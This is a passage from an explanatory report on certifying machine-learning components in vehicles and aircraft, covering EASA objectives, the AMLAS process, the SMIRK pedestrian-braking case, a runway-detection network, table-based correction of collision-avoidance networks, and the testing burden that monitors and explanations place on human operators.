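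Two of EASA's objectives are particularly hard to meet. LM-04 requires a numerical bound on how much worse the network may perform on new inputs than on its training examples. EASA accepts that the usual statistical bounds are too loose for large networks. A bound that allows an error rate of up to 100 per cent, for example, is true but useless. LM-10 requires verification against a set of requirements, which can itself be hard to write.

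*Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021) divides the assurance of a learned component into six stages. Each stage ends with a diagram in which developers fill in a claim, the evidence for it and the assumptions behind it. Together, the six diagrams form the component's safety case.

| AMLAS stage | What developers do | Evidence it yields |
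|---|---|---|
| 1. Scoping | Work out which of the system's safety duties fall on the network | A requirement in plain terms, such as "identify pedestrians at the crossing from 50 metres away" |
| 2. Safety requirements | Translate it into something measurable | A limit such as "no box drawn round a pedestrian is more than 10 per cent too large", with a review of whether the limit is right |
| 3. Data | Set requirements for relevance, completeness, balance and accuracy | Three separate sets of data, and a report justifying them |
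| 4. Learning | Train the network and test it | A log of design choices, and the developers' own test results |
| 5. Verification | Have other people test or prove its properties on data the developers never used | Independent results, and a log explaining the choice of tests |
| 6. Deployment | Install the network in the whole system and try it in realistic scenarios | Integration results, and a log of the errors to expect |

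Under the first stage of AMLAS, developers can take human supervision into account when they decide how good the network has to be, and they should consider automation bias. But in the network's safety case, they then assume that the requirement they set is correct. The evidence for that belongs in the safety case for the whole system, which AMLAS does not cover. Developers could test the assumption in Stage 6, where scenarios can include users, but no stage is devoted to evidence about people.

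Both processes started with networks trained on fixed sets of examples. EASA's proposed Issue 3 adds reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error. *Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components* (Imrie, Stefanakos and colleagues, 2025) adapts AMLAS to reinforcement learning, using a simulated delivery vehicle. Such a program produces its own data as it acts, so a training plan and two test plans replace the three sets of data. The simulator then needs the scrutiny that images would otherwise get, because if its dynamics are wrong, the program learns to drive a vehicle that behaves differently from the real one.

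### SMIRK, an emergency brake in a simulator

The Swedish workshop participants had favoured a "safety cage", a monitor that rejects images unlike the training data. A later project in the same series built one for SMIRK, an emergency brake that exists only in a driving simulator. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (Borg, Henriksson and colleagues, 2022) presents the safety case, published with the code, the data and all 34 documents that AMLAS requires.

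SMIRK is designed for simple conditions, in which the car does at most 70 km/h on a rural road in clear daylight, with no other traffic and at most one pedestrian, who is upright. When the radar finds an object less than four seconds from a collision, a network called YOLOv5s, with about 7.5 million weights, looks for a pedestrian in the camera image and draws a box round anyone it finds. A second network, the monitor, compresses the contents of the box into 1,024 numbers and rebuilds the picture from them. It does this well for pictures like those it was trained on and badly for others, so a large difference between the original and the copy marks the object as unfamiliar. If the monitor accepts the object and it also passes some simple rule-based checks, the car brakes as hard as it can.

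The simulator's catalogue had eight human figures and five plain shapes, such as cones and pyramids. The developers trained both networks on three of the figures and one of the shapes. Engineers from another company then tested the networks on three other figures and two other shapes, in about 209,000 images. A detection counted as correct if the network's box and the true box overlapped on at least half of the total area they covered.

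| Requirement | Limit | Network alone | With the monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Images with a correct detection, within 80 m | At least 93% | 96.1% | 94.4% |
| Missed pedestrians, within 50 m | At most 7% | 0.18% | 3.2% |
| False detections per image, within 80 m | At most 0.1% | 0.21% | 0.015% |
| Runs of five images with two or more misses, within 80 m | At most 1% in the specification, 3% in the results | 0.13% | 2.3% |

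Borg and colleagues conclude that the system with the monitor meets every requirement, but this depends on the limit used in the last row. The written specification allows more than one miss in at most 1 per cent of five-image runs, while the results use a limit of 3 per cent. Under the written limit, neither version passes, because the network alone fails on false detections and the network with the monitor fails on repeated misses. A safety case is supposed to let outsiders find this kind of discrepancy, and Borg and colleagues deserve credit for publishing enough to make that possible.

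Within 80 metres, the monitor cut false detections from 330 to 23 but raised the number of images with a missed pedestrian from 210 to 2,972, about nine extra misses for each false detection removed. All the extra misses involved people less than 50 metres away. In the published breakdown, 2,546 of the 2,762 extra misses were images of the male construction worker. The training images had included two men and a woman in casual or business clothes. The monitor worked as designed by rejecting things that looked unfamiliar, even though the operational design domain explicitly includes road workers.

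The results were better in whole-system tests. SMIRK braked at the first opportunity in all 25 scenarios with a pedestrian, including four with the construction worker, and avoided a collision in 23. In one of the other two, a pedestrian who started 20 metres away ran towards a car travelling at 58 km/h, and SMIRK braked but barely slowed the car before the collision. SMIRK never braked for a plain shape in 13 scenarios or in 13 slightly altered versions of them. Even if these were a fair sample of such encounters, 26 tests without a failure would be compatible with a failure rate of up to 11 per cent.

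The hazard analysis justifies accepting nine misses to remove one false detection on the grounds that a driver can do nothing about a car that brakes hard for no reason, but can brake for a pedestrian whom SMIRK has missed. This is more reasonable for an emergency brake, where the driver is still driving, than for a self-driving car. But the argument is slightly circular, because the system matters only when the driver has failed to brake, and the safety case relies on that same driver to brake when the system doesn't. No driver took part in the trial, and since SMIRK has no display, a driver would not know that the monitor had rejected a pedestrian.

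Borg and colleagues acknowledge other gaps. The simulated scenes contained only what somebody had put there, so they included almost none of the bins, bushes and shadows that a network might mistake for people in the real world. Every figure had the same radar signature. The industrial partners were so wary of liability that the project removed most records of who had contributed what, which weakens the traceability that a safety case normally depends on.

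### A landing system examined from the inside

SMIRK's evidence comes almost entirely from the network's outputs. In *Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System*, Valentin, Bruvik and colleagues (2026) tried to add evidence about how a network reaches its answer.

Their network finds the four corners of a runway in a camera image, and other software can use them to calculate the aircraft's position. It is a vision transformer, which divides the image into 256 patches and describes each one with 384 numbers. Its median error on test images was 1.9 pixels, which is close to the limit, since an error of more than two pixels can make the calculated position wrong by hundreds of metres, mainly along the flight path. The mean error was 4.4 pixels because the errors were much larger on some images, such as those with a partly hidden runway.

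They wanted to show that the network relies on features of runways and not on incidental features of the pictures. The method has four steps:

1. A program searches the lists of 384 numbers for recurring patterns, and finds 512 such that each patch is roughly a sum of eight or fewer.
2. The images come from four sources, a flight simulator and three collections of aerial or satellite views. A pattern that appears about equally often in all four counts as content, for example a runway edge. One that appears mostly in one or two counts as style, such as the colours of a particular map service.
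3. Each pattern gets a score for how much the output depends on it:

   reliance = weight in the output layer × how often the pattern appears × its average strength when it does

4. They add up the scores of the content patterns and divide by the total.

Content patterns accounted for 82 per cent of the total. The pictures support the labels to some extent, since the content patterns that Valentin and colleagues show respond to threshold markings, tarmac edges and the horizon.

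The 82 per cent is hard to interpret. A second network, trained without a pretrained starting point, scored 80 per cent despite a median error of 3.2 pixels, so the score did not separate the better network from the worse one, as Valentin and colleagues acknowledge. The two measures also overlap. A pattern common in all four sources counts as content, and being common raises its reliance score, so part of the 82 per cent may come from how the measures are calculated. If all four sources show clear skies, a pattern that depends on clear skies would also count as content. Testing this would require removing individual patterns to see whether the network's answers changed, which Valentin and colleagues leave for later. They also say that certification would need a specification of which patterns ought to be content, so the missing specification that Goodloe describes is a problem for the network's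 internal patterns too.

They built a monitor from the same patterns. It signals the system to discard the answer if too few of 34 selected patterns are present. The test was partly easy by design, because the runway was either in the frame or had all four corners outside it. The monitor gave a higher score to an image with a runway than to one without in 96 per cent of pairs. This figure is not a rate of misses or false alarms, which would depend on where engineers set the threshold. The test also had no separate categories for fog, damaged markings or half-hidden runways.

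The pilot selects which runway the network should locate, and a coloured square in the corner of the image indicates left, right or centre. The network needs this input because about 64 per cent of the images are from airports with parallel runways, and the image alone does not show which one the pilot wants. If the pilot selected the wrong side, the network could locate the wrong runway accurately and the monitor would detect all the expected patterns.

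### Correcting a network with a table

The collision-avoidance networks in the laboratory tests approximate a table that already contains the right advice. Christensen and colleagues, at the German Aerospace Center, use that table to correct every known mistake in the networks' advice. They call the result a safety net and tested it on two simplified open-source systems, one for turns and one for climbs and descents.

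A program runs the network on every combination of inputs in the original table and compares the network's advice with the table's. Wherever they differ, the program stores the table's advice in a smaller table of corrections. In flight, the system rounds the current situation to the nearest combination and looks it up among the corrections. If it finds an entry, it gives that advice, and otherwise it uses the network's. The combined system therefore matches the original table at every combination in it, however bad the network is, although a worse network needs more corrections.

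| | Turns | Climbs and descents |
|---|---|---|
| Networks | 40, each with 3 hidden layers of 100 units | 9, each with 5 hidden layers of 100 units |
| Combinations checked | 2.2 million | 36.5 million |
| Network right by itself | 99.65% | 97.77% |
| Size of networks | 3.2 MiB | 1.4 MiB |
| Size of corrections | 1.5 MiB | 221 MiB |

Both systems answer in under a tenth of a millisecond on a desktop computer, and aircraft need new advice only once a second. Christensen and colleagues argue that the design meets LM-04 and LM-10 outright, because the original table is the requirement and the program has checked every input, so there are no new ones on which the network might do worse.

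The guarantee holds only at the points in the table. For turns, the directions in the table are 9 degrees apart, so an intruder 4 degrees to the right is treated as dead ahead, and one 5 degrees to the right is treated as 9 degrees to the right. The original system avoids these jumps by blending the values from neighbouring points. An earlier safety net, from 2021, used formal proof to cover the regions between points, but only for fixed speeds and a single value of the time to closest approach.

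What the network contributes is also unclear. Christensen and colleagues compare their sizes with the 4 GiB that a full table would need, but that table covers far more situations than their simplified versions. A plain list of the best advice at each of the 2.2 million points for turns, at one byte each, would take about 2 MiB, less than half the size of the safety net. For climbs and descents, the list would take about 35 MiB instead of 223. Since the safety net already rounds its inputs to these points, the list would give the same advice without a network. Christensen and colleagues suggest storing the corrections more compactly, which might reduce the 223 MiB to about 20, but the list could also be halved, because half a byte is enough to store nine possible pieces of advice.

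The network might save memory at full scale, where Christensen and colleagues estimate 1.2 billion combinations for each part of the turning system. They have not built that version, and they warn that its corrections would take up much more space. The trial establishes a way to argue for the safety of a network that can be checked against a table already specifying its job, but no such table exists for a pedestrian detector.

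### What has passed at the middle level

Some learned functions may not need a new assurance process. Christensen and colleagues report that researchers have shown machine learning to be compatible with conventional development assurance up to DAL C, the design assurance level for major failures. They cite a classifier that recognises runway signs and broader work on low-criticality airborne systems. They say the standard methods are not enough at higher levels.

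The claim is about compatibility on paper and in demonstrators. The paper on runway signs describes its system as "certifiable", which does not mean that an authority has approved it for service. The limit to Level C makes sense, however. Level C requires tests to execute every statement of the program, and a few images are enough to do this for any network. It does not require the finer coverage that has no useful equivalent in a network. Level C is also the highest level at which EASA will accept supervised learning for now. The agency's first rule proposal leaves room for "controlled experimentation with AI in lower-risk areas", according to AIN's *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation* (2026).

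### What a monitor asks of the operator

All three designs put something simpler, or at least separate, between the network and the outcome. The operator therefore doesn't have to understand what 7.5 million weights will do, which nobody can learn. A driver, for example, can instead learn that a car hands back control when it gets dark.

In the example from Hawkins and colleagues, the pedestrian detector works only in daylight, so the car measures the light and returns control to the driver below a stated level. The driver has to know this limit, recognise the handover, and be ready for it. Light is easy to measure, and the driver can see it fading, which gives some warning. But the handover comes when pedestrians are also becoming harder for the driver to see.

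People describe a network's operating conditions in terms that make sense to people, and these can differ from what the network and its monitor respond to. To a driver, "clear daylight, rural road, one upright pedestrian" fully describes SMIRK's conditions, and a construction worker clearly falls within them, but the monitor treated him as something new. A change to the image that no driver would notice can also alter a network's output while every stated condition still holds. Proofs about such changes do not help the driver much. Hawkins and colleagues point out that someone can know a network tolerates pixel changes of up to 0.06 and still know little about how it copes with rain.

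Borg and colleagues ran into the same mismatch while building the monitor. When they gave it the whole image, it detected nightfall and heavy fog, which a driver would notice anyway, but it couldn't tell a plain shape from a person because the background outweighed the difference between them. Using only the contents of the box fixed this but made the monitor unreliable for objects closer than 10 metres, so they switched it off at that range. A driver would probably not guess that the check on false detections is off for the nearest objects.

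An engineer could describe the boundary in the network's terms instead. The landing monitor does this with its 34 patterns, but a pilot on final approach cannot use such a list. It seems more practical to search for places where the two descriptions disagree and tell operators about them in words, such as "may not recognise people in work clothes". Behaviour descriptions like this helped people in some experiments, but they cover only the failures that somebody has found.

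A monitor's error rate also depends on the images it receives. In the developers' test images, SMIRK's monitor rejected 20 of about 101,000 correctly detected pedestrians within 80 metres, or 0.02 per cent. In the independent test it rejected 1.8 per cent, about 90 times the rate. The developers' images contained a casually dressed woman and a man in business casual clothes, who resembled the people in the training images. If a manufacturer had given drivers the false rejection rate from the first test, it would have greatly understated the rate found in the second.

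SMIRK does not alert the driver to its rejections. If it sounded an alert for each one so that the driver could take over, the driver would hear one about every five or six seconds while a pedestrian was in view, assuming ten images a second, a rejection rate of 1.8 per cent and evenly spread rejections. The rejections would probably cluster instead, with constant alerts for one pedestrian and none for the next. Drivers who heard many false alerts might start to dismiss them, as the breast radiologists dismissed their tool's marks.

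### Arguing that an explanation works

A safety case that relies on an operator's understanding should state that understanding as a claim and support it with evidence, like any other claim. The York guidance begins to address this by classing interpretability, the degree to which people can make sense of a model, as a property that may need testing with people. This involves putting the network into its application and having experts evaluate the explanations.

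Its example is a system from Google DeepMind that diagnoses diseases of the retina. Before it reaches a diagnosis, the system produces a map that divides the scan into regions. Hawkins and colleagues suggest checking whether clinicians can interpret the maps without seeing the diagnoses. This is sensible, because a clinician who has already seen the diagnosis may read it into the map.

In an AMLAS diagram, the top claim might be that clinicians notice when the system's diagnosis is unsafe. Narrower claims would support it: the map reflects what the system used, clinicians can read it, they have time to look at it, and they overrule the diagnosis when the map contradicts it. The suggested test supports only the claim that clinicians can read the map. The claim that the map reflects what the system used is easier to support here than with a heat map, because the system produces the map on the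 way to its diagnosis instead of adding it afterwards. To test whether clinicians overrule the system, experimenters would have to plant wrong diagnoses and count how many the clinicians overruled. The biased chest X-ray trial shows why this last claim needs its own evidence, since the heat maps there made the bias visible but clinicians did not regain most of the lost accuracy.

### One claim about an operator, in numbers

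Suppose a system gives unsafe advice once in 10,000 hours, and the safety target is one unsafe outcome in 10 million hours. The operator has to make up the difference:

(1 in 10,000) × (share the operator misses) ≤ 1 in 10 million

The operator may therefore miss at most one in 1,000 pieces of unsafe advice. By the 3/n rule, showing this with 95 per cent confidence takes about 3,000 trials without a miss. If there is one miss, it takes about 4,700.

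Even in the best group in the Berlin experiments, 4.5 per cent of students followed the wrong diagnosis. An operator who missed the same share of unsafe advice would leave 45 unsafe outcomes in 10 million hours instead of one.

A manufacturer can ask less of the operator by improving the system:

| Operator must catch | Trials without a miss | Unsafe advice allowed | Failure-free hours needed to show it |
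|---|---|---|---|
| 99.9% | 3,000 | 1 in 10,000 hours | 30,000 |
| 99% | 300 | 1 in 100,000 hours | 300,000 |
| 90% | 30 | 1 in a million hours | 3 million |
| Nothing | None | 1 in 10 million hours | 30 million |

Doing more of one kind of testing reduces how much of the other is needed. The combination in the first row requires 3,000 trials with people and a modest amount of running time. The one in the third row requires only 30 trials, but a single copy of the system would have to run for more than 300 years. Combining two claims that each have 95 per cent confidence also gives a result with at least 90 but less than 95 per cent confidence.

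The trials have to use planted errors, because waiting for real ones takes too long. Hawkins and colleagues describe a six-month hospital trial in which clinicians can override the system. One copy of the system running day and night for six months would produce unsafe advice about 0.4 times on average, so in most such trials the clinicians would have no unsafe advice to override. But people who meet many planted errors may become more watchful. If a project the size of MAHALO ran all 3,000 trials, each of its 32 controllers would face 94 errors, whereas a controller who works 1,000 hours a year with the real system would see one in ten years. Testing 3,000 people once each would give a more realistic result, but few professions could spare that many people.

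A monitor can, in theory, reduce the share of unsafe advice that the operator must catch. If it stops nine out of ten pieces of unsafe advice, the operator needs to catch only 99 per cent of the rest, which takes 300 trials to show. Those trials must use the unsafe advice that the monitor lets through, which may well be the most plausible. The monitor must also be running during the trials, because people who rely on alerts may look less carefully when there is no alert, as the driver in San Antonio seems to have done.
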